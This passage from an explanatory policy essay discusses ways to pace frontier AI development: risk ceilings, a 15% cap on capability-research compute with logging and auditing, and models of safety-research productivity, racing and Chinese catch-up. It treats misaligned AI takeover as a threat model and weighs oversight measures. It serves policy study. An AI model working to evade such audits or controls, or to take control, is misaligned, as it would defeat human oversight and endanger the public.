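Lifland and colleagues prefer the risk ceiling if assessors can do it well, because it rewards safety directly. A company with a safe method could advance quickly, and rivals would have a reason to agree on a safer method even if it was ten times less efficient. But assessors would be guessing at a number that nobody can observe, and a government could abuse such a subjective rule. Even a low ceiling could also allow a high total risk. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 30 months, the total hazard would be 0.9, and the chance of catastrophe would be 59%.

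### The 15% cap

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for limiting compute. It would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research at 15%. In its example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 19% for serving customers, 4% for other research, including safety, and 4% for software that watches for misuse. Most of the rest is idle.

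To apply the cap, a company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which kind of chip, for how long and with which model. It would convert chip hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs. Anything that makes models more capable would count towards the cap, even if it also makes them safer. The company would publish the totals regularly, and an independent auditor would verify them.

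Counting mixed work towards the cap prevents an obvious evasion, but it can also hold back useful research. The 2017 method of training AI on people's judgements was mixed work, so its inventors would have had to compete for the capped 15% of compute. Larsen and Dean admit that the definition has many edge cases. They think its exact wording matters little as long as a company cannot use uncapped compute to advance capabilities much.

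They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", the period of very fast progress they expect once AI automates AI research. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. Cutting research's share of compute from 64% to 15% divides research compute by about 4.3. If a company's total compute doubles every six months, it needs 6 × log₂(4.3), or about 12.6 months, to regain the research compute it had before the cut.

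The delay should be somewhat shorter than that, because the company keeps making progress in the meantime. The economist Li Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of research compute. A company at 15% then works at 48% of its former speed, and development that would have taken 18 months takes 27, a delay of nine months. The length of the delay depends on how fast compute grows and how much research relies on it, and both are uncertain.

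Larsen and Dean think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking control. They would use the year to set up a longer-lasting system, preferably through an international agreement.

### Why low risk and short delay can conflict

A government that paces AI may want to promise both that the danger will stay low and that the delay will be short enough to stay ahead of foreign rivals. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan shows that the government can guarantee both only if it knows a lower bound on how productive safety research will be.

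The model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at almost every mental task. A company divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Compute doubles every six months. Capability research advances the frontier faster as AIs improve, because they help with the research.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that protects people from every later model as well as the current one. The monthly hazard is

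hazard = (hazard without any safety knowledge) × e^(−S)

so adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves the danger. The unprotected hazard includes both state hazard and step hazard, and it rises steeply as models become more capable. In Gan's main scenario, three-quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months.

The numbers in that scenario come from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a government limited each company's risk and added about a year of delay, the chance would be about 40%. Gan works backwards from the 40% and finds that a month of safety research with 5% of compute would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

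The two promises are a ceiling on the hazard of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and a maximum delay of 12 months. Keeping both takes a minimum amount of learning:

1. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard is about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers have to halve it about 5.8 times.
2. With all compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months. Twenty times the usual safety compute makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, because extra compute brings diminishing returns.
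3. Meeting the ceiling therefore takes at least 17.2 months.
4. The company has 30 months (18 at full speed plus 12 of delay). If safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, as productive as assumed, no plan can keep both promises.

A real plan needs more than the minimum, because the company also has to develop the model. Under Gan's plan, the company uses all its compute for safety research for a year, without advancing capability. By then total compute has quadrupled, so the company can follow the full-speed schedule with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50% and use the other 87.5% for safety.

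Under this plan, a government would keep both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. The table shows what a government could promise, depending on the lowest productivity it cannot rule out.

| Lowest productivity, relative to the assumed value | Minimum months of learning | Can both promises hold? |
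|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2 | Yes, with a loss of 4.1% of five years' services to customers |
| 0.69 | 24.9 | Yes, with a loss of 13% |
| 0.6 | 28.7 | Unknown |
| 0.5 | 34.4 | No |

The plan would be harder to carry out than the 13% loss suggests. Customers would receive nothing for 30 months, and the loss looks small only because, in the model, AI services are worth far more later in the five years. A private company could hardly survive that long without revenue. The plan in the top row is more realistic. It stops services for 7.5 months and then gives customers 39% of compute, but it depends on safety research being as productive as assumed.

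All these inputs are judgments. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, and the 75% is one group's opinion. Other forecasters put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. A lower figure would not change the 0.57 or the 0.69, because Gan lowers the ceiling along with the danger. The results depend on early lessons remaining useful for later models. If half of that knowledge became useless, the plan would fail even at the assumed productivity. Amodei's comparison of early models with bacteria suggests that some of it would.

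If safety research is less productive than assumed, a risk ceiling keeps the danger down by extending the delay, to 25 months at half the assumed productivity and 52 months at a quarter. A compute cap or a lag follows a fixed schedule, so the danger rises instead. If safety research achieved nothing, a compute cap that caused a one-year delay would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a lag that caused the same delay would raise it by 16.8. The lag does worse because it slows research most near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous.

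Even then, an early one-year pause would lower the chance by 4.7 percentage points, because compute would keep growing during the pause and the company would afterwards pass through the most dangerous levels more quickly. That benefit disappears if rushing makes each advance more dangerous, as critics of pauses fear.

### Why one company's restraint achieves little

Gan (2026) uses the same scenario in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* to ask how fast rival companies would choose to go. Three companies each decide what share of compute to devote to capability research, while safety research stays at 5%. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. If there is none, the companies compete for a commercial prize, and each month of lead improves a company's odds of winning.

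| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumes the 18 months by setting the value of a head start so that racing companies choose that speed. Gan then calculates what the companies would do under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff.

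At racing speed, if one company slowed down enough to finish a month later, the total hazard would fall by about 0.028. That company would lose about as much by waiting, 0.0025 because it prefers to get money sooner and 0.025 because it would be less likely to win the prize, so it has no reason to slow down. If all three finished a month later, the hazard would fall by 0.083. No company's chance of winning would fall, so each would lose only the 0.0025. All three would gain from a rule requiring the delay, but each would also gain by secretly breaking it.

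Restraint by one company therefore achieves little. If that company cut its research to 0.06%, the level in the common rule, its rivals would slow only from 50% to 35%. By Gan's formula, they would finish in about 20 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, and this drop is 27% of the one that a rule binding every company would produce. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 2 to 3 days for Anthropic's delay is consistent with this small effect.

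Safety rules without a limit on speed also lose some of their effect. On 29 September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but accepted no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, requiring each company to spend 25% of compute on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The companies respond to the lower danger by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. Adding a common limit on speed to the same safety requirement would lower the chance to 4%.

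If companies fully shared their research, they would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. With every finding published immediately, no company could get ahead, so speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. Each company's research would also advance all the others' models and add to the danger from all of them, so each company would have to weigh the whole increase in danger.

Bostrom and Gan reach opposite conclusions about openness because Bostrom imagines a leader that still has rivals to beat, while Gan assumes everyone publishes everything immediately. Real companies would publish late and withhold some findings, which would restore part of the race. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read what the companies published.

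In Gan's two models, the chance of catastrophe also depends heavily on how a company uses a year's delay. At the assumed productivity, the chance after a 12-month delay is 47% if the compute taken from capability research goes to customers, and 2% if everything except essential development goes into safety. These percentages are no more certain than the judgments behind them, but the comparison suggests that a cap should specify where the freed compute must go.

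### Whether China would catch up

A common rule for American companies would not bind Chinese companies, but Lifland and colleagues argue that it would still slow them because they learn from American models. One way they do this is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. The American methods that Chinese companies could copy or steal would also be less advanced.

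ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely. Limiting American compute would use up much of the US lead, but probably not all of it, because China is short of chips. If American companies instead kept developing at full speed but released each model six months later, Chinese companies would have to learn from older models, and the gap might hardly change. However, delaying releases does not slow progress inside the American companies.

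The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind and would take about a year to catch up if American frontier development stopped, because it would have nothing new to copy. Gan's 12-month limit comes from the one-year estimate. The United States could probably accept a delay of one year, but not the 51 extra months under the unlimited common rule. Lifland therefore disagrees with Amodei about how much a domestic slowdown can achieve. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious.

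Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also wants tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Romero reports that a writer in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his September proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The accusation has some basis, since Amodei asks the United States to restrict China now and China to cooperate eventually. The controls would give American companies more time to be careful, but they may make an agreement harder to reach.

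Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for such an agreement, would have the two countries pause frontier research for a couple of years and check that neither cheats. Semafor's *View* compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. The signatories of the July statement made a more modest request. They asked for verification tools first, since neither government could trust an agreement it couldn't check.

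### Motives, lost benefits and doubts about the danger

Critics see Anthropic's delay as advertising. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, by Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had already told investors of a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October, before Amodei presented it to the public as a safety measure. Nobody outside the company had seen the original date or can confirm when training starts. Anthropic also released new models ten days before its shares began trading. The shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence about the effect of the delay.

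The critic accepts that the delay probably happened, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A company can profit from a measure that is also good for safety, so its motive matters less than whether outsiders can check the result. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made this point about earlier, temporary slowdowns at Anthropic. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and that companies should use the time for serious preventative controls. A common rule limiting research could also reduce competition by protecting the companies that are already ahead.

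Slower progress would also delay benefits such as cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour, which Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American policy group, mention in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. Bostrom's calculations about people who will die while they wait apply here too. The loss might be smaller than it seems, since existing models have many uses that people have not yet developed. A cap that moves compute from research to customers would speed up the development of those uses, and Semafor's writer thinks current abilities could support years of innovation even if frontier research stopped.

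Many of the proposals also assume that automated research will make AI progress much faster, which is not certain. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR credits much of the increase to AI itself. But models are still weaker at choosing problems and judging results that have no clear score, and experiments still need compute even when a model can think of them quickly. In Sherburn's tests, the models' final scores kept rising at the old rate.

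If the sceptics are right, a ceiling set by careful assessors would rarely slow anyone down, but a fixed 15% cap would delay useful research for little gain in safety. Fist and Khan therefore recommend preparing now with measures that would do little harm if the danger proves overblown. People outside governments and AI companies can also do more to fund preparation than any other part of pacing.

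### What patient funders could pay for

A funder can help most by measuring how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, a government with better evidence about this knows which promises it can make, and may find them easier to keep. One useful study would take safety methods developed on one model and test them on each of its successors for several years, to find out how much early knowledge still applies. Researchers would need to run the same tests each time and have continued access to old models, which companies have little commercial reason to maintain. Similarly, Lenski's laboratory could compare bacteria across decades only because it had kept frozen samples from the start.

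Verification tools would also remain useful as models change. Auditors need reliable records of what chips are doing, ways to tell training from running models for customers, and ways to check a company's secret work without revealing it to rivals. They also need a tested method of separating safety research from capability research. If companies develop these tools alone, each will decide which of its work the rules cover. Outside developers need time to earn trust, so funders should start supporting them before anyone imposes a cap.

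A cap would also free compute that safety researchers may not be ready to use. Larsen and Dean give a second example in which capability research falls from 64% to 19% of a company's compute. Of the 45 percentage points freed, 32 go to customers and 7 go to other research, including safety, which rises from 4% to 11%. A company with a million chips would still have 70,000 more for this other research, and the number of people who can lead good safety projects would not grow as quickly.

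Patient funders could train those people and pay them to plan experiments in advance. They could also negotiate with companies to let outside researchers use some of the freed chips. If a cap delayed dangerous systems by only a year, a team that spent the first six months hiring would lose half of that time.
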